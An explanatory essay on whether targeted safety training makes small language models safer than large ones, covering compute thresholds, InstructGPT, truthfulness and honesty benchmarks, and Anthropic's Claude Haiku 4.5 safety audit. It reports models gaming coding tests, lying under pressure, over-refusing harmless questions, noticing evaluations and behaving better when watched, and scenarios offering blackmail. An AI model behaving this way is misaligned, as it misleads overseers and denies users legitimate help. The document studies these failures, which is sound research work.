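# Can targeted training make small AI models safer than larger ones, and should policy care?

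## What "small", "targeted training" and "safe" mean

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer builds one by running a very large amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and changing those numbers a little at a time until the network predicts the text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Models vary widely in size, and the largest can generally do the most, so lawmakers worried about serious harm have tended to look at them first. But some small models, trained with particular care, do better on safety tests than much larger ones, and a few small models are dangerous because of what their developers trained them to do.

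Suppose a regulator has enough staff to examine only one of two new models. One is a large general-purpose model with ordinary safety training. The other has a fiftieth as many parameters, and its developer spent months choosing its training data and the requests it should refuse. Most people would examine the large one. That may well be right, but the choice assumes that risk grows with size, and both "risk" and "size" have more than one meaning.

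### Parameters and compute

A model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of adjustable values in it. An "8B" model has 8 billion parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single multiplication, for example, is one FLOP. The figure 10^25 FLOP, which comes up often in AI law, is ten trillion trillion operations.

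A short formula connects the two measures:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running the model forward takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which is a small part of the total unless the passages are very long relative to the model's dimensions.

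Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a simple case because it is "dense", meaning that the model uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, two-thirds more than the Llama model. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many sub-networks, with a routing step that sends each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion as N, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Llama model's compute. With all 671 billion, it would give about 6 × 10^25, more than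 the Llama model's. The convention for such models, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows in its compute estimates, is to count only the parameters active per token.

Newer models can still rank differently by parameter count than by training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took about a quarter of the compute to pre-train.

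| Model | Parameters in total | Used per token | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
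| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Mixtures of experts are only part of the explanation. Under the formula, a developer with a fixed compute budget can also trade parameters against tokens, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Of two older dense models from DeepMind, Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used slightly more compute, by the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Even very small models can rank in opposite orders by parameters and by compute. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) works through one language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and another with 1 billion parameters and nearly nine times the compute.

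Still, there is a practical limit to how much compute goes into training a small model. To reach 10^25 FLOP, an 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on 10^25 ÷ (6 × 8 billion), or about 208 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which had an unusually long training run for its size, was trained on 36 trillion. Small models therefore fall well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in EU law, and further still below the 10^26 in California's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU law presumes a model that reaches its threshold has the capabilities of the most advanced models. All these figures are for pre-training, the long first phase. Later training adds to them, in some cases a good deal.

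### Three ways for a model to be safe

If someone asks a chatbot whether two cold medicines are safe together and it makes up a confident answer, that is a failure of *default behaviour*. Default behaviour is what a model tends to do in ordinary or test use when nobody is attacking it. Researchers also call these tendencies propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

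*Robustness* is how far good behaviour survives attempts to break it. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a teenager how to make a firework, then give the recipe when asked for a scene in a novel in which a character makes one. Rewording a request to get round a refusal is called "jailbreaking". Testers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that get a harmful answer. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can also attack it by training it further until it stops refusing.

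A *dangerous capability* is an ability that would enable serious harm if somebody misused the model or the model acted badly, even if the model normally refuses to use it. For example, a model that finds security holes in a company's software so that engineers can fix them also has the skill to break into that software, even if it would refuse to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice already has AI developers look at propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts, as well as capabilities.

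A model can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another, so calling it "safer" means little without specifying the sense. For example, a small customer-service bot might be courteous and seldom wrong about refunds, but break its rules at the first clever prompt. It would have very little chemistry or hacking skill to misuse. A leading general-purpose model might sometimes flatter its users and resist nearly every trick, but be able to help a criminal write malware if someone removed its refusals. The bot has better default behaviour and less dangerous capability, while the large model is more robust.

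These senses of "safe" also get mixed up in measurement. A weak model asked for a nerve agent recipe may comply but produce nonsense. That response counts as a successful attack on a test that scores willingness, but as a failed one on a test that scores whether the answer would work. A strong model may refuse the same request every time even if it could answer correctly without its safeguards. A model's safety gap is the difference in its harmful performance with and without safeguards, and this gap can be wide even when the attack success rate is low.

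Two facts about a model's circumstances also matter, and the first is its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. The researchers are concerned about bias. A slight political slant in one conversation hardly matters, but the same slant across millions of conversations could shift public opinion, even if the model is far from the technological frontier. They think such harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly happening already. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users in early 2026. If each user had one conversation a week and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be at least 700 bad conversations every week. Small models are cheap to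 run, so a developer can easily offer one to a very large number of people.

The other is whether anyone can withdraw the model after its release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it. An open-weight model has public parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain. The European Commission can ask a provider to recall such a model from the market, but a recall cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

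### Kinds of targeted training

Targeted training is training meant to change safety-relevant behaviour or knowledge. Developers have four main ways to do it:

- Filtering pretraining data takes harmful material out before the model learns from it, as Meta did when it removed websites likely to contain unsafe content from the Llama 3 data.
- Fine-tuning on preferences or refusals continues the training of a finished model on examples of good answers, or on pairs of answers of which people preferred one.
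- Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller inherits much of the larger one's ability and possibly some of its habits.
- Narrowing trains a model for a single job, as with Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to check the text going into and coming out of a chatbot.

These methods affect different senses of safety. Filtering targets dangerous capability, since a model cannot easily pass on what it never learned. Preference and refusal training changes default behaviour and some part of robustness, but usually leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Narrowing a model to one job removes most of its abilities, including harmful ones, unless the job itself is harmful. Distillation, by contrast, is mainly a way to make small models more capable. It also weakens the link between a small model's capability and its measured compute, especially because the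 European Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model from the smaller model's total.

Some evidence suggests that the same amount of targeted training helps a small model more than a large one. Near the end of pre-training, Meta's researchers gave Llama 3 models a small amount of extra high-quality mathematical text, including practice problems from two standard tests. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24 per cent on the easier test and 6.4 per cent on the harder one, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. The researchers' explanation was that the large model could already reason well enough without the practice. But this result is about mathematics and may not carry over to safety. Being able to solve school problems doesn't give a large model a comparable head start on refusing to help with a poison, because which requests to refuse is partly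 the developer's choice.

### Pulling "risk tracks size" apart

The regulator's hunch contains at least three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

*Larger models behave worse.* This claim is about default behaviour. If it were true, scores on honesty or harmlessness would fall as the models in a family grew, a pattern known as inverse scaling. There is some reason to expect this, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the mistakes and prejudices people repeat. But a larger model is also better at following instructions, including an instruction to be careful, so we can't tell from theory alone which way the effect should go.

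Larger models could be easier or harder to break than small ones. A large model can interpret requests in ciphers or rare languages that a small model can't, which gives an attacker more ways in. The same ability could also help it recognize a harmful request despite the disguise. How easy a model is to break probably depends a lot on how hard the developer worked on refusals.

*Larger models can do more harm.* This claim has the best prior support. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute increase. Where data is plentiful, doubling the parameters cuts the error by about 5 per cent. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general, which could include dangerous abilities, though prediction error doesn't measure harm or any particular skill.

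Most of the policy argument for counting compute depends on this last claim. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter on the grounds that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy and recommends using it to decide which models to evaluate, then using the results to inform what the developer must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more bluntly that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk and compute is one step further removed. These positions are compatible, since a filter can be worth having even if it misses some dangerous models, provided somebody knows what it misses. A compute filter would miss a small model that its developer trained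 for one dangerous task.

A well-behaved small model is therefore not, by itself, an argument against a compute threshold. The threshold is based on what large models could do, not on how models behave by default. A compute threshold also does little to help a regulator whose main worry is bias or bad medical advice, because the argument from scaling doesn't show that default behaviour gets worse with compute.

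Each claim also has two versions, because "small" can refer to parameters or to training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but was trained with less compute. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists parameter count, training data and compute as separate criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, which seems sensible.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

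To learn how size affects safety, a researcher should compare models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Four things most need to stay the same.

A comparison of model sizes should hold the developer fixed, because companies disagree about what a model ought to refuse, and a gap between two companies' models may reflect only that disagreement. It should also hold the training recipe fixed, which is harder than it looks. The Llama 3 models come in several sizes from one developer and were trained in broadly the same way, but their training still differed. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens and the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the small model and about 39 for the large. Meta then used the large model to improve the smaller ones in the later stages of training. If the small model beat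 the large one on a safety test, the cause could be its size, its much longer training relative to its size, or the use of the large model to improve it.

Release date matters because methods improve. DeepSeek reports that in its own tests, the base version of V4-Flash, the smaller of its two 2026 models, beat the base version of the older and larger V3.2 on most benchmarks. A new small model may outscore an old large one only because it was released a year or two later.

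Models must also be compared on the same test with the same settings. V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning problems when it is allowed to generate more intermediate text before answering, so if one model is allowed more of this "thinking" than the other, the results will partly reflect that difference. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If large models do this more readily than small ones, and behave better when they do, tests of default behaviour will make the large ones look safer than they are.

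Holding the training recipe fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of size. Targeted training changes the recipe, so isolating its effect requires comparing the same small model with and without it. The comparison that makes headlines is between a carefully trained small model and an ordinary large one, which differ in both size and training. It can show that a small model may be safer than a larger one on a particular test, and one good example is enough to refute the claim that this never happens, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the training.

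## InstructGPT and the early results on truthfulness

The best-known comparison between a carefully trained small model and an ordinary large one dates from early 2022. Two years earlier, OpenAI had built GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text, mostly from the internet. When people gave it an instruction, it often continued the text instead of answering. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments.

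Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3 models of three sizes further training and called the results InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score.
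3. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. The model generated an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns to score answers from labellers' comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of one point gives 73 per cent and a gap of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. The third step also penalises the language model for drifting far from the version produced by the first step, because it could otherwise find answers that score well without being good.

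Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

But this is weak evidence about size, because only the small model had been trained with human feedback. When the large model got the same training, it did better still, and labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The experiment showed that this training did more to improve answers than a hundredfold increase in parameters, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers were sending. Developers now give practically every chatbot some training of this kind, so few people have to choose between a small model with it and a large one without it.

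Labellers' preferences don't measure safety, either. During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, and the toxicity results are what one would expect from that instruction. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but no fewer when it didn't.

When the prompt asked for toxic text, the two larger InstructGPT models wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity score rose from 0.26 to 0.51 at 6 billion parameters and from 0.29 to 0.40 at 175 billion. It barely changed at 1.3 billion, probably because the smallest model was worse at following the prompt.

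InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests made of paired sentences that differ in, for example, a person's gender. An unbiased model would assign both sentences in a pair the same probability. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful widened the gap between the two probabilities.

### Why larger models repeated more myths

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which it can't. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94 per cent of the questions they tried. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58 per cent.

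With the standard prompt, GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew. It was truthful on 37 per cent of questions at 350 million parameters, 32 per cent at 1.3 billion, 24 per cent at 6.7 billion and 20 per cent at 175 billion. Lin and colleagues had expected this inverse scaling. If people often write that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts text better is more likely to repeat the claim. More scale should fix errors that come from learning a pattern badly, such as a wrong answer to 1241 × 123, but make these "imitative falsehoods" more common.

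There is an obvious objection. The researchers had thrown out questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test was stacked against it. They ran several checks:

- GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that they had not used to select questions, showed a similar decline.
- Changing one to three words, so that a question became ordinary trivia, reversed the trend, and larger models did better.
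- Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

The imitation explanation still holds up fairly well. A bigger problem is that the small models were truthful partly because their answers contained little information. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror." If only answers that are both true and informative count, the smallest model loses its lead, scoring 14 per cent to the largest model's 18 per cent.

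Ouyang and colleagues later tested InstructGPT on the same questions. They used automatic scoring, so their GPT-3 figures differ somewhat from those above. For the standard InstructGPT, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, because without it the model got worse at other tasks. The table gives the share of truthful answers with and without that mixing.

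| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| 6 billion | 22.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |
| 175 billion | 28.4% | 71.2% | 75.5% |

The small InstructGPT that labellers liked so much was no more truthful than a model of the same size without this training. The small version trained without mixing was nearly twice as truthful as the largest GPT-3, a much larger model, but lost some of its other abilities. In both versions, the largest model gained the most from the training. Meta found the opposite when it gave its Llama 3 models extra mathematics.

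Later training changed the trend as well as the scores. In an update to their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that scores on a multiple-choice version of the test were rising with size again for the largest InstructGPT, Anthropic and DeepMind models. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, the model still showed the decline with size. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models have since reversed the trend on TruthfulQA.

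A more recent paper, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), measured how much training it takes to correct false answers in models of different sizes. Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until their error rate fell below a fixed target. The compute required scaled as N^−0.05, where N is the parameter count, so a model 144 times larger needed only about a fifth less. The result is much weaker if the target is relative to each model's starting error rate, and the test used only two-choice questions. Still, the experiment gives no sign that truthfulness is harder to train into large models.

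### Saying "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers want good scores on these tests, so they end up building models that guess.

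OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the paper, illustrates this with the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last three are derived from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
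| One point off for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |
| Three points off for each wrong answer | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it is wrong almost three times as often. With any serious penalty for errors, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. Its score is still below zero, though, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat it.

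Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. Suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and the model has probability p of being right. The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

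*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, reports that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once the questions stated the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate before because it withheld answers. Leaderboards have been slow to change, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that they still can't distinguish a model that is 85 per cent accurate and abstains on 5 per cent of questions from an equally accurate one that abstains on 40 per cent.

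Both of OpenAI's models are small, so comparing them shows what training can do but little about the effect of size. OpenAI makes a separate argument for small models, using the example of a question asked in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply respond that it can't answer, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This is a matter of calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can be well calibrated even if it can answer few questions correctly, and OpenAI says that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

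This holds when a model has no information about a subject, but that is the easy case. A small model also has partial information about many subjects, and there it has the same problem as a large model with less ability to solve it. *Second Guess* (2026) cites research in which smaller models are more overconfident and calibration generally improves with scale. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about what a robot sees. Larger models within a family abstained more reliably when they should, but size was a poor predictor of this across families.

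Other comparisons across families are just as mixed. *Know2Guess* (2026) found that a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was not consistently better at recognising the limits of its knowledge than a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that deducts points for wrong answers, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were both among the models with less knowledge but few confident errors. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but when they didn't know an answer they usually gave a wrong one.

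*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models sometimes abstain better than 70-billion-parameter base models. This comparison is lopsided in the same way as InstructGPT's, because only the smaller models were fine-tuned. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a fairer test of training. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model to abstain according to a stated level of acceptable risk. As that level was lowered, the model's wrong answers on hard mathematics problems fell faster than those of frontier models or of Qwen3 with standard reinforcement learning.

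The largest models have room to improve. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models when they came out, on SimpleQA with the penalty for wrong answers stated. When the penalty was three points or more, all four scored below zero.

A model can also abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. Know2Guess reports that, under the standard prompt, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused 67 per cent of questions, including harmless ones, as if they broke a safety policy. A test that counted those refusals as recognising uncertainty would rate the model very highly.

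### Honesty under pressure

A model can have the right answer and still state a falsehood, which an accuracy test won't catch. Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure this. Each of its 1,500 cases puts a model under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement for an organisation that would benefit. The testers separately ask the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief.

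Ren and colleagues measured how training compute correlated with accuracy and honesty across 27 models. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

The second figure probably makes small models look better than they are. Their answers to the neutral questions are less consistent, and a model with no stable belief in 40 per cent of cases can lie in at most 60 per cent. The correlation also combines models from different developers, and these differ a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 lied in 54 per cent of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 28 per cent, although Llama took more than ten times as much compute to train. The safer conclusion is that scale alone did not make models honest, since it is much harder to tell from these data whether it made them less honest.

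Honesty can also change a lot while size stays fixed. Ren and colleagues found that a short instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 by 12 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and by 9 at 13 billion. Training the models' internal representations to resemble those produced by honest prompts raised the score by 7 points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, with no retraining. The method raised the share of honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK from 54 to 81 per cent. The gains were largest on facts the model already knew or had in its prompt, and smaller when it was pressured to make up statistics.

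## Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that scored better on alignment

The small InstructGPT beat a large model that had received no comparable training. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more even comparison between three chatbots that had all gone through its safety training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Haiku 4.5 had a statistically significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic called it, "by this metric, our safest model yet".

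Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so calling Haiku 4.5 "smaller" relies on the company's description and on the model's price, speed and product tier. Haiku is Anthropic's small, fast line, Sonnet is the middle one and Opus is a larger one. Haiku 4.5 cost $5 per million output tokens and Sonnet 4.5 cost $15, according to The Decoder. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the next Opus model, gives that model's price as $25, a third of Opus 4.1's, which means Opus 4.1 cost about $75. One early customer found Haiku 4.5 up to four or five times faster than Sonnet 4.5.

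These figures rank the three models by size but don't show how much they differ. Prices also depend on hardware and competition. A year later, Anthropic cut the price of its small model to a tenth. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the new price is the same as that of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. The matching price doesn't imply that the two models are the same size.

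### How the audit works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes the test behind the claim. An auditor model, Sonnet 4.5, held conversations with the model under test and tried to draw out bad behaviour. It wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), played the user, and made up tools and the results they returned. If one approach failed, it could rewind the conversation and try another.

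Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading. Anthropic scored 830 transcripts on 18 criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. The headline criterion, "misaligned behaviour", is a catch-all. It covers both helping a user do harm and doing something harmful unprompted. Narrower criteria include:

- flattering users or encouraging their delusions
- deceiving users
- leaking information to expose wrongdoing when nobody asked for it
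- inappropriate attempts at self-preservation
- helping someone steal a model
- continuing a harmful reply that the auditor has already begun.

The audit mixes default behaviour with robustness, because only some scenarios put the model under pressure. Each score is an average over all the scenarios, including many in which the behaviour is very unlikely to come up, so a score of 2 per cent would not mean that a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time. Anthropic advises readers to compare scores between models instead.

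On the headline criterion, Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 and far better than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not differ greatly on any single criterion. Anthropic was more cautious in the system card than in the announcement. It thought Haiku 4.5 was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, but said it was not confident enough in such fine comparisons to claim this.

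A significance test checks whether a gap in scores is larger than chance variation between transcripts would produce. It can't detect a flaw in the evaluation, such as a model behaving well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer", in a claim like the one about Claude Haiku 4.5, means a better score on a set of tests that somebody built.

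### Where the small model did worse

Anthropic described the exceptions as minor. The table shows results from some of its other tests.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Clearly uneven treatment of opposing political views | 10% | 3.3% | 14% |
| Correct answers on a bias test when the text settles the question | 71.2% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
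| Cheating on coding tasks that had tempted earlier models | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 30% | 53% | 80% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks when told not to | 23% | 20% | 45% |

For the political test, Anthropic asked the model to argue both sides of an issue and compared the answers. Haiku 4.5 argued both sides, but sometimes wrote prose for one and a short list of points for the other. It favoured the left-leaning side on mandatory prison sentences and the right-leaning side on gun regulation. It was as even-handed as Sonnet 4.5 when it answered straight away, but less so when it reasoned at length first.

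The bias test consists of questions about people from different social groups. Haiku 4.5 did worse than even Haiku 3.5 when the text contained the answer, but its mistakes hardly leaned towards stereotypes, so they look more like reading errors than bias.

In the first set of coding tasks, cheating mostly meant writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Haiku 4.5 did this more often than Sonnet 4.5, but far less often than Haiku 3.5, which cheated on 60 per cent of the tasks.

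Results were mixed on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the model will read. When the models operated a computer with no extra safeguards, Haiku 4.5 resisted 72 per cent of attacks and Sonnet 4.5 resisted 78 per cent. With Anthropic's attack detector switched on, Haiku 4.5 resisted 92 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 resisted 83 per cent.

Anthropic also found a slight bias in Haiku 4.5 towards its own maker. Given performance figures for three anonymous AI models, Haiku recommended Model B. When Anthropic labelled Model A as a Claude model and kept the figures the same, Haiku recommended Model A and gave a new reason. It didn't switch its recommendation when the performance gap was large.

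### Less able to do harm

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 with lighter safeguards than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. It based that decision on separate tests of dangerous capability, not on Haiku 4.5's alignment scores.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches a model's safeguards to its capabilities, and AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) requires stricter safeguards than ASL-2. For biology, Anthropic assesses whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon. It tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, including some without the training that makes a model refuse, and reported the version that scored highest overall, so refusals could not have lowered the results.

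Anthropic mainly compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, an older model it had released under ASL-2. On a set of virology questions with images, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.32 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.36. On two longer virology tasks, Haiku 4.5 scored higher on one (0.76 to 0.60) and lower on the other (0.17 to 0.58). Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was not reliably good at this work.

The policy also sets a threshold for autonomous work, which a model reaches by solving half of a set of hard software problems. Haiku 4.5 solved 37 per cent. The policy sets no threshold for hacking, where Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 22. All of these tests were automated. Anthropic skipped the slower trials with human participants because Haiku 4.5 was not at the frontier.

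In one test, Haiku 4.5 behaved worse than Haiku 3.5 but didn't show a dangerous capability. When testers asked how to make the smallpox virus from scratch, Haiku 3.5 refused outright, while Haiku 4.5 gave a long list of caveats and then a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to be useful to anyone.

### Why it might have scored better

Haiku 4.5 was the newest of the three models, and training methods improve over time. This probably explains most of its lead over Opus 4.1, because Sonnet 4.5, the other recent model, also cheated much less than Opus 4.1 and treated political views more evenly. Small size alone doesn't produce good scores, since Haiku 3.5 was also small and behaved badly. Release date explains much less of the slight gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out two weeks apart.

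The training also differed, though Anthropic has published little about how. For instance, it taught Haiku 4.5 to track how much room remained in a conversation, so that the model would neither stop early nor run out of space. Later research suggests that training choices matter a great deal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on a test that gives models an opportunity to blackmail someone. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on its separate automated alignment assessment, and that teaching the principles behind good behaviour worked better.

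If Haiku 4.5 got more of the right kind of training than Sonnet 4.5, that could easily account for a slight lead. To test this, Anthropic would have to train models of two sizes in the same way and audit both.

A more awkward possibility is that Haiku 4.5 recognised the tests. Anthropic found that in 9 per cent of the audit transcripts, the model remarked that it might be under evaluation. It did so somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Opus 4.1. The audit used a filter to make scenarios more realistic. In an earlier version without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was over seven times that of Opus 4.1.

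The model mentioned being tested in 9 per cent of transcripts. If recognising the test lowered the misalignment score by 20 points in each of them, the average over all transcripts would be 1.8 points too low, which might be enough to reverse a slight lead. Nobody knows the true effect, and it could be zero. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so 9 per cent is the minimum share of transcripts in which it did.

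Test awareness was an even bigger problem in Anthropic's tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it commented so often that the scenarios looked like tests that Anthropic declined to treat the results as reassuring. Some of the same caution applies to the perfect blackmail scores of later models.

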